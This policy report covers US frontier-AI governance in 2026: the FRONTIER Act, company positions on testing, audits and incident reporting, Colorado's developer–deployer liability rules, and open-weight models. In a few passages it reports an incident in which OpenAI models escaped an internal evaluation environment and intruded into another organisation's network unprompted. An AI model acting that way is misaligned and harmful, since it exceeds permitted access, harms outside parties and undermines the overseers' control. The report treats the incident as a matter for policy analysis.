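In the meantime, the government had restricted two Anthropic models without using that process. Sen. Mark Warner's office describes the events in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners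 use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

In the Warner letter, five Democratic senators asked for published standards and a right of reply for companies. They also raised a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. By then the government had shown that it could block a model under export-control law. It was still unclear whether Congress would write a law for that purpose, and with what limits.

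The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives its introduction as 23 July 2026 and its first stop as the Energy and Commerce Committee. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
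|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed outside verifier to assess risk continuously |

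The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on new findings, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The bill would also displace state laws on the same subjects.

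The bill therefore licenses verifiers but not models, so a developer could release a model without permission. The government could intervene only in an emergency. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gives employees no way to report violations, a protection that both OpenAI and Anthropic had requested in June.

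### Who could stop a release?

The largest difference between the companies' 2026 papers concerns what happens when a test goes badly.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It suggested that a government agency look for four violations: missing safety documents, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

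Anthropic was careful to limit this power. It listed the agency's authority among "possible approaches" rather than its recommended provisions, and said governments could start with something lighter. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for any remedy. Under another, it could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of a model's risk. The second option would make the decision depend heavily on the outside evaluator, whom the developer hires. This explains why so much of the paper is about evaluators' independence, including suggestions such as pooled funding, government ratings and random assignment in high-stakes cases.

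*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a well-known comparison of the companies, describes Anthropic as supporting an agency with explicit power to block a release. This sounds firmer than Anthropic's framework, which supports such a power in principle but leaves its form to governments. The comparison draws on the framework and two other Anthropic statements, including a September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

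OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but OpenAI said CAISI should not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

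The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed the blueprint, noted that the strength of this check would depend on CAISI's resources. An underfunded agency would miss deadlines, and releases would go ahead before testing was finished. The institute identified legal liability for severe harm as the backstop, and OpenAI said that developers should have no blanket protection from it. However, liability applies after the harm has occurred, while a pre-release test is supposed to prevent it.

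In 2023 OpenAI supported licences for future models with dangerous enough capabilities. In 2026 it wrote that increasingly capable systems were beginning to show abilities that raised concerns about cyberattacks and biological misuse. By its own account, then, its condition for new duties was starting to be met, yet it no longer proposed a licence. It did demand actual tests in 2026, whereas in 2023 it had offered only to discuss the design of a licence. The 2023 plan was stricter for a model that turned out to be dangerous, but the 2026 plan would probably require more work for an ordinary release.

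OpenAI changed its position again in September, after the July incident. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that, because capabilities had jumped, OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before. He did not say who would have the authority to order a stop.

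Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

Google wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, which it called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), it compared FARO with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied suitable testing standards. FARO's board would include industry representatives and independent directors.

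The stockbrokers' regulator can fine its members and expel them. Google did not say what FARO could do to a developer that gave a false attestation, so it is unclear how strong the proposal is. If FARO could expel a company, and only members could release frontier models, its powers would be close to licensing. If it could only receive attestations, companies would be promising to do what they had already said they would do. Either version is a change for Google, which in 2023 thought existing agencies were enough.

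Meta rejected any review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he proposed instead that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Early access could warn officials about new abilities, and in 2023 Anthropic had also wanted assessments during training. But a partly trained model lacks some of the finished model's abilities and safeguards, so officials could not use it to check what the public would receive.

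Pielemeier and colleagues based their November 2026 account of Microsoft's position on the company's 2023 blueprint, which proposed licences for models and data centres. The blueprint predates Microsoft's 2025 preference for voluntary frameworks, so it is weak evidence that the company still wants licensing.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept some form of independent audit in their 2026 papers, but they want the auditors to check different things.

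Google proposed yearly "procedural" audits by established audit firms to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditors would work from a standard set of documents, and the company could correct problems before they finished their report, which would go confidentially to FARO. Audits against common technical standards could come later, once those standards existed.

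Google was also unclear on whether these audits would be compulsory. Its paper gives FARO the job of ensuring that companies take part in them. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), the post in which Google's president of global affairs introduced the paper, describes them as "independent, voluntary audits". A study would probably record support for an audit duty if it coded only the paper, but the opposite if it coded only the post.

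OpenAI wanted large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the law's safety requirements, including whether each developer had carried out its own framework. It also wanted organisations certified by CAISI to conduct periodic technical assessments. These would cover model security, systems used internally before release, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In 2023, the company had only asked questions about outside assessors.

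Anthropic wanted each covered developer, within six months of a law's passage, to engage at least one independent evaluator to challenge its conclusions. The evaluator would have access to the developer's best models and the unredacted version of its risk report. It would publish a review of whether the developer's reasoning holds up, whether its redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagrees with its estimate of the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature market of evaluators did not yet exist. It had raised the same obstacle about red teamers in 2023, when it wanted good outside testing in place before the duty began, but in 2026 it was willing to let the duty create the demand.

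Public access to an audit's findings may be as important as the audit. Anthropic's plan would let a journalist read an outsider's criticism of a company's risk assessment, while Google's would give the auditors' report only to FARO. The FRONTIER Act falls between them because it would require publication of a redacted audit report.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

Developers accept disclosure more readily than any other duty. In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said that frontier developers should publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and address severe risks. Google noted that most of the leading companies already had one. A law requiring one would therefore change little for them unless it also specified what the framework must contain.

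Anthropic proposed the most extensive obligations. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act's training threshold and the placeholder in Google's paper are both ten times as high, but Anthropic's financial test would still exempt small firms.

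Anthropic and OpenAI were the two developers that favoured registering training runs in 2023, but neither company's 2026 framework asks developers to tell the government about a large run before it starts. The risk reports and assessments of internal models would provide some of the same information, but only after a model exists.

Incident reporting has gone from a minor subject to a common demand. In 2023 OpenAI did not mention it and Anthropic wanted a framework for it. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a 15-day deadline for reports to a government agency, while OpenAI and Google supported a reporting duty without specifying a deadline. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies and found that only Meta explicitly called for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

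The definitions of an incident matter as much as the deadlines, as the July break-in by OpenAI's models illustrates. OpenAI's June blueprint covered incidents "involving deployed models", but these models were in an internal evaluation. Anthropic's list covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophe, stolen weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. An intrusion into another organisation's network that hurt nobody may not fit any of these. The FRONTIER Act's summary simply lists "loss of control", which is broader.

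In September Lehane closed part of the gap on OpenAI's side by proposing that companies promptly notify an organisation in writing if their models get past its security during development or evaluation and reach protected systems or information. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones to include. This is one of the few cases where a particular event seems to have changed what a developer would accept, and OpenAI made the change within about two months.

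### Who moved

The table lists positions by company and year. Pielemeier and colleagues chose the five developers they considered most vocal and left out Amazon, whose row is nearly empty. A dash means that none of the sources named above gives the company's position.

| Company | Testing before release | Licence or power to block | Independent audit | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
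| OpenAI | 2023: voluntary, or a condition of a licence. 2025: voluntary. 2026: required once CAISI is ready | 2023: licences for dangerous future models. 2026: no power to block | 2023: undecided. 2026: required yearly | 2023: own system cards. 2026: required | 2023: silent. 2026: required | Dropped licensing, accepted required tests and audits |
| Anthropic | 2023: required. 2025: required if risks prove critical. 2026: required | 2023: halt unsafe releases. 2026: supports a way to block, with limits | 2023: supports outside auditors. 2026: required | 2023: required, partly confidential. 2026: required and public | 2023: design a framework. 2026: within 15 days | Little, apart from a softer request in 2025 |
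| Google | 2023: voluntary. 2026: attest to an industry-funded body | 2023: no single AI regulator. 2026: attestation, no stated power to block | 2023: useful but difficult. 2026: yearly, on procedure, "voluntary" in one account | 2025: warns against broad rules. 2026: publish a framework | 2026: supports | From existing agencies to a new supervised body |
| Microsoft | 2023: part of licensing. 2025: voluntary frameworks | 2023: licences for models and data centres | 2023: outside testing tied to licences | 2023: yearly reports, registry of high-risk systems | — | Less emphasis on licensing by 2025, 2026 position unclear |
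| Meta | 2023: voluntary. 2026: rejects review before release, offers access during training | 2026: opposes | 2026: silent | 2023: voluntary. 2026: silent | 2026: cooperate with law enforcement | No move towards a legal duty to test |
| Amazon | 2023: voluntary | — | — | 2023: voluntary | — | No recorded change |

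## Who should carry the obligation: the developer, the cloud provider or the deployer?

Frontier developers' proposals mostly put duties on frontier developers. But a model usually reaches the people it affects through several companies, and a law can put a duty on any of them. Suppose a bank refuses a loan on the advice of software. One company may have trained the underlying model, another may have turned it into a credit-scoring product, and a third may have rented out the computers it runs on. Each of these companies, including the bank, could help prevent an unfair refusal, and each has a reason to prefer that another carry the duty.

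| Company | What it can see | What it controls | Why it would rather not carry the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model's design, instructions and terms of use | It cannot see its customers' decisions, and its liability would grow with every sale |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines and how heavily they use them | Access to the machines | It does not normally look at customers' work, and they could move to a rival that asks fewer questions |
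| Deployer | The decision and the person it concerns | Whether to use the model's output, and how | It cannot see inside a product it bought |

The maker of the credit-scoring product belongs in two rows because it buys a model it can't see inside and sells the bank a product the bank can't see inside. European firms that build on others' models are in the same position.

### The role-based argument

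Businesses often argue in their comment letters that each duty should go to the company with the information and control needed to carry it out. Policy specialists call this a role-based approach, and it works well in easy cases. When a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans, for example, only the developer can describe the training data, and only the bank can tell an applicant why it refused the loan. If a law required the developer to explain the refusal, the developer would have to guess or stop selling to banks.

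In its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), a July letter to Colorado's attorney general, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state to say that the developer of a general-purpose tool is not responsible when a customer uses it for an important decision about a person. This would apply only if the developer had disclosed the tool's capabilities and limits and had not designed or marketed it for that use. The Chamber also wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract.

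The Chamber asked for a limit that protects developers, which is a little surprising because most of its members are at most deployers. But many large companies are both developers and deployers. NetChoice (2026), an association of internet companies, told Colorado that its members would be both under the same law. A company in both roles gains from any rule that narrows either one.

The argument's weakness is that information and control are not fixed. A company can demand documents from its supplier or avoid asking for them, and a duty that depends on what the company knows gives it a reason not to find out. For example, under Colorado's current law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that makes a component is not a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's "actual knowledge".

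### Cloud providers and foreign customers

A cloud provider may be the only outsider able to notice a very large training run that the developer has not disclosed. In its May 2023 blueprint, Microsoft adapted the rule that banks must check who their customers are. Under its version, developers of powerful models would know which cloud their models run on, companies would know which customers use the models for sensitive purposes, and the public would know when AI had made a piece of content. The duty to know the customer would fall on whichever company dealt with that customer directly, whether developer, cloud operator or application maker. This rule assigns duties by role, but a company the size of Microsoft could follow it more cheaply than a small competitor.

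The Commerce Department proposed a narrower, compulsory version in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's order of October 2023.

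The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training runs but left in place the 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks.

The proposal's identity check suits cloud providers better than its other half, which would have required them to judge from outside what a customer's finished model might do. A provider knows who pays the bill and has, or can get, the information needed to check identity, but it doesn't usually know what a customer is training. A customer could also divide its work between two providers, neither of which would see the whole run. The developer always sees the whole run, and the quarterly reports that the department proposed for developers in September 2024 would have covered these split runs for companies within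 US jurisdiction, but that proposal also failed. The main duties in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, all fall on developers.

### How Colorado divided the blame

Colorado has argued longer than any other state about how to divide duties between developers and deployers. In 2024 it passed a law that required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis, the bill's sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser almost immediately signed a letter promising to change the law.

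An attempt to amend the Colorado AI Act failed in the 2025 regular session. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, attributed the failure partly to a dispute between developers and deployers over who should be responsible for how a model is used.

Legislators tried again in a special session that August, when Rodriguez proposed making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full amount from either company, which then has to recover the other's share itself. If each company owes only its own share and the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may get no more than $30,000.

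The deal collapsed within a day. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, and The Colorado Sun (2025) quoted his claim that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had all come together. But Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful". Deployers also had reason to object, because joint liability could make them pay for a developer's mistake. BSA, the software sellers' association, told reporters that the proposal "fell short", according to the Kiowa County Press. The legislature only moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

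Polis then set up a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The group met in private. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. On 1 May, legislators introduced a replacement bill based on the group's draft. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

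The replacement, which companies call the ADMT Act after its term "automated decision-making technology", takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that it drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties are to provide information. Developers must give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer review by a person where that is commercially reasonable.

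On liability, the Act takes the course that Rodriguez had tried to avoid in August. Courts divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable under the Act only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The Act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. It does protect deployers by generally barring developers from using contracts to make customers pay for the developers' own discrimination. Rodriguez said of the outcome, "Everybody lost and everybody won," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

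The working group had settled the main question of blame before the attorney general asked for public comments on his rules. The letters below therefore mostly concern which decisions the Act covers, and how much a deployer has to explain and how soon.

### The US Chamber and Colorado's draft rules

The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Jordan Crenshaw, who runs the US Chamber's technology centre, commented on both drafts.

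The first dispute was about timing. In September, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a grace period after the final rules, or at least a clear statement that enforcement would be lenient at first. The office answered that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the hearing, objected that a policy statement is not binding and that the office had not defined those words. It asked that the duties in the rules begin no earlier than 12 months after publication and that the office publish an estimate of their cost.

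Businesses fairly complained that the final rules would arrive only shortly before they applied. But the Act's own duties begin on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready, as Byte Back (2026), the privacy blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, pointed out. Delaying the rules by a year would therefore spare companies the stricter details, but they would still have to send notices and explanations, with less official guidance on what to write.

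Crenshaw's requests on enforcement would matter for longer. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw wanted "knowing" and "repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected violations, so a company that made the same isolated error with several applicants could still have 60 days to fix it. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure duties. For the first year, the legislature gave his office $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, so enforcement was likely to be light in any case.

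### When does a tool influence a decision?

The most important dispute was over how much a system must influence a decision to be covered by the Act. The Act covers a system only if companies use it to "materially influence" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The system's output must be more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. Below that threshold, the deployer owes the applicant nothing under the Act and the developer owes the deployer no documents. Raising the threshold therefore relieves the whole supply chain, even when the request seems to be made on behalf of deployers.

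The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for whether a factor in a decision is negligible. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, a factor is negligible if it was not a substantial factor in the decision. Both versions presume material influence if the output is about the person concerned, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

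If a recruiter sees that software has scored an applicant 31 out of 100, reads the application, and rejects it, the rules presume that the score mattered. Under Standard 1, the employer's best defense would be that the recruiter recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score, but in this example she did not. Under Standard 2, the employer could point to her expertise, her authority to decide, and her own review of substantial other information that supported the rejection. The employer would probably escape the Act under Standard 2 but might well not under Standard 1.

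Business groups wanted the easier test. CCIA (2026) had asked in July for rules presuming that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision. It preferred California's threshold, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, to Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California counts a person as involved if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. Standard 2 brings Colorado much closer to that test.

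Crenshaw backed Standard 2 in September, and the October draft adopted it. He then asked for a further change, arguing that the presumption should not apply when an expert reaches the same conclusion as the software from separate evidence, because agreement does not prove that the software influenced the expert.

He is right about that, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer holds the records. Agreement with the software is also just one of three conditions that must all be met, so deleting it alone would make the presumption apply more often. The important part of his request was the replacement, which would be based on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review. In July the Chamber had said the test should be whether a person can override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". An employer whose recruiters accepted every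 score could pass that test if its paperwork was good.

Consumer groups considered the same rules too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

### Where nobody has the duty

The role-based argument works only if the roles together cover the whole chain, and Colorado's Act may leave gaps in at least two places.

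Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, against the chatbot's terms. The developer must give customers documents only for uses that it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the system for, so it owes this employer none. The employer still has to explain the chatbot's role to a rejected applicant. If it offers a human review, the reviewer must understand the principal factors behind the ranking, but no one has to supply that information. The employer remains liable for discrimination, and a careful one would buy a tool made for hiring. A careless one may be unable to give applicants the explanation they have a right to.

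The US Chamber's requests would leave another gap over personal data. The October draft required deployers to name the sources of the data behind an adverse decision, including data brokers, and presumed that deployers knew their vendors' sources. Crenshaw asked the office to accept categories such as "public records" instead of names and to drop the presumption. The Act partly supports him, because a deployer has to report sources only to the extent that the developer supplies the information. He also argued that listing categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. That argument is weaker, because the Act lists "categories" and "sources" separately, and "sources" would add little if it meant only categories of sources.

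Both requests are reasonable on the role-based view, because a developer shouldn't answer for a customer's choices and a deployer cannot easily trace data through a chain of brokers. But granting both could leave an applicant with no company required to identify the broker that supplied a false record.

The Act also did not account for outside vendors that run the software on a deployer's behalf. The attorney general's office asked which company should be responsible when a staffing agency operates a tool, deals with the applicants and passes the results to an employer. Its draft rules also created a category of "midstream developer", a company that builds another firm's covered system into its own product. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documents and pass them on. This is a sensible fix because the duty moves with the product,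 but a midstream developer can only pass on documents that the original developer had to write.

Employers also have an interest in stronger duties on their suppliers. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, noted that fuller disclosure by developers could help its clients choose which tools to buy. In its letters, the US Chamber mostly sought to limit disclosure, so it may not have represented the views of employers that wanted more of it from developers.

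### Banks and other deployers

Banks and insurers also argue that other laws already cover them. Federal law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, and Colorado accepts that notice in place of its own if it also meets the Act's requirements. Crenshaw wanted the state to drop that condition and to exempt routine credit underwriting already under federal supervision from the Act. The exemption would remove a large part of lending from a law that explicitly covers lending.

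The US Chamber took a similar position in New York City. Testifying in October on a package of AI bills, Tomkowitz (2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*) opposed requiring an outside party to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. He wanted the city to limit such duties to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace mandatory approval with risk assessment and documentation. He also objected that broad definitions would cover ordinary business software that poses less risk than "frontier or high-impact" systems. This position suits the Chamber's members, few of whom train frontier models.

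### Agents and the NIST docket

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, make roles harder to divide. The developer trains the model, a software company may connect it to email or payment systems, and the customer decides what it may do. The Boston Consulting Group wrote to NIST in March 2026 that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to do, according to the Technology Policy Institute's review of the docket. The deployer and its software supplier largely control those permissions.

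The most common position in the docket, which Amazon, Microsoft and ITI all took, was that NIST should extend its existing guidance rather than create a separate regime for agents. They wanted NIST to add supplements on agents to documents that companies already use, including its AI Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of security controls. The trade associations, including BSA, CCIA and TechNet, asked for the guidance to be voluntary and risk-based.

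A month earlier, the American Bankers Association had joined nine other industry groups in asking the Commerce Secretary to keep the risk framework voluntary and flexible, according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026). BSA, ITI and TechNet also signed, so the sellers and at least one important group of buyers agreed on this point. In March the bankers' association filed a joint letter on AI agents with the Bank Policy Institute's technology division, mainly about threats, security practices, limits on deployment and wider policy. JPMorgan Chase and OpenAI each covered those subjects and how to assess an agent's security.

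NIST did not ask, in any of its five groups of questions, which company should be legally responsible when an agent causes harm. The agreement among commenters in the docket is therefore about the form of the guidance. A developer and a bank could both want to extend the same framework while each expected the other to do most of the work.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and several security firms argued that safeguards inside the model are not enough and that at least one strict control must sit outside it. They are probably right about the engineering. Their approach would also be convenient for developers, because the company running the agent would have to provide part of the protection.

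Business software companies such as Docusign, Intuit and ServiceNow wanted human approval to depend on how independently the agent acts and how much is at stake. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. A software company can build that checkpoint, but its customer may be able to switch it off.

Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions. Until NIST or Congress changes those definitions, an agent could cause harm without either the developer or the deployer having an incident to report.

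ACT, an association for app makers, spoke for small developers and was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. It warned NIST not to write guidance that only companies with huge computing resources could follow. The Technology Policy Institute thought there was only a modest risk for now that large firms would capture the process, because the filers work at many layers of the technology. But it noted that a voluntary NIST standard can become the measure of reasonable care in a negligence suit, or a condition of a government contract or an insurance policy. Judges, purchasing officers and insurers would then decide who carries the duty, and a small developer that could not meet the standard might lose business even though no law required it to comply.

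## Should safety obligations cover models with openly released weights?

Rules for developers usually assume that a developer keeps some control over its model after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a customer, add a safeguard or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. If it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this with copies people have already downloaded. Since 2024, companies have disagreed about whether this means open models need stricter rules than closed ones, the same rules, or fewer.

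### What a developer gives up

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes how releasing a model's weights gives users control over it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a malicious user can do this to remove its safeguards, then share the altered model. The developer can ask a site such as Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing models, to take the weights down, but people who already have a copy can share it by other means. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which protects confidential data such as medical records but prevents the developer from seeing how they use it.

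Some safety obligations work better than others once a model's weights are public. If a researcher finds, a week after release, that the model gives detailed help with a dangerous virus, the developer can warn the public and fix the next version. But it would have little to put in an incident report, because it would know only what other people told it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's release, but that would not affect copies already in circulation.

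Pre-release testing therefore matters far more for an open model, and it is harder to do well. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that testers should try the changes a malicious user might make to an open model, including further training, because such a user can often remove the safeguards around it.

### The letters to NTIA in 2024

NTIA's consultation on open weights closed on 27 March 2024. None of the companies and trade associations summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* asked the government to restrict open weights. This is weak evidence about the comments as a whole, because the initiative promotes open-source software and chose the letters it found compelling. Its summary also gives the total number of comments as 362, while NTIA counted 332, and does not explain the difference.

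Many of the letters relied on marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Microsoft (2024) argued that distributing a model widely would hardly matter if it were no more dangerous than information already on the internet. The idea is sensible, but it favours release while evidence is thin, because someone has to show the added danger before a restriction is justified.

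Meta (2024), which had released its Llama 2 model openly, argued that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead and leave a gap for other countries to fill. It opposed "hard law at this time" and wanted common technical standards first and federal legislation later. But Meta did not promise to release every model. It had withheld Audiobox, which generates speech, because people could use it to imitate someone's voice, and a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It also wrote that releasing a model might not make business sense, given estimates that training one would soon cost over $1 billion.

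Hugging Face (2024) had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it made one of the more precise arguments. It argued that open weights are riskier than a hosted service only when the misuse requires further training that the service would not allow, harmful output is easy to recognise automatically, and the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. Publishing the weights therefore adds little danger if the hosted service is easy to fool. This argument was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens as the safeguards on closed models improve.

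IBM asked NTIA to protect open innovation, which it thought would make AI safer and the country more competitive. Mozilla drafted a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Google called for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks and praised open models for letting smaller organisations compete.

Microsoft mostly recommended voluntary frameworks and gradual release, but it made an exception for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under this exception, the model or the computers running it could need a licence, however widely the developer distributed the model. This is narrower than the licensing Microsoft supported in 2023. A reader who coded only the summary at the front of Microsoft's letter would miss the exception.

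OpenAI supported both open and closed release but gave reasons for keeping its best models closed. It had recently worked with Microsoft to find and stop hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on behalf of foreign governments. With access to the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

OpenAI thought that anyone training a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars should assess it for catastrophic risk and reduce any serious danger before release, whether the model was open or closed. It exempted cheaper models, for which the assessment might take up much of the budget. It presented this as good practice and did not ask for a law. The weak point is the assumption that more expensive models are more dangerous. Hugging Face noted that Databricks, a data company, had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million,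 and Meta argued that further training could make smaller models dangerous with far less computing power.

Anthropic's position in 2024 is harder to establish. CDO Magazine lists the company among those attending an NTIA event on open weights before the deadline. The Open Source Initiative's summary includes no letter from Anthropic, but it also omits the one OpenAI filed.

ITI, the technology trade association, told NTIA that the companies that build, adapt and use a model share responsibility for managing its risks. Databricks went further, arguing that the obligations should fall on deployers and that open weights should be allowed even for the most capable models. Both positions resemble the role-based argument that each duty belongs with whoever has the information and control. Publishing weights moves control to the user, and Microsoft's letter accordingly assigned users of open models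 responsibility for what they do with them. That works for a hospital that adapts an open model. But a duty on users does very little to stop a criminal, and in that case the developer's decision to publish was the last point at which anyone could apply a safeguard.

### Monitor now, restrict later

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" but be ready to do so. It found too little evidence to show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency wanted officials to collect evidence, including through compulsory audits if appropriate, set thresholds for particular risks, and act when a model crossed them. Possible actions included licensing before release and allowing public access only through a hosted service.

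The plan depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If a closed model learns to find serious software flaws in January and open models can do it by September, officials have eight months to decide whether to act. A restriction imposed after that achieves little. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model, and that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend partly on other countries adopting them.

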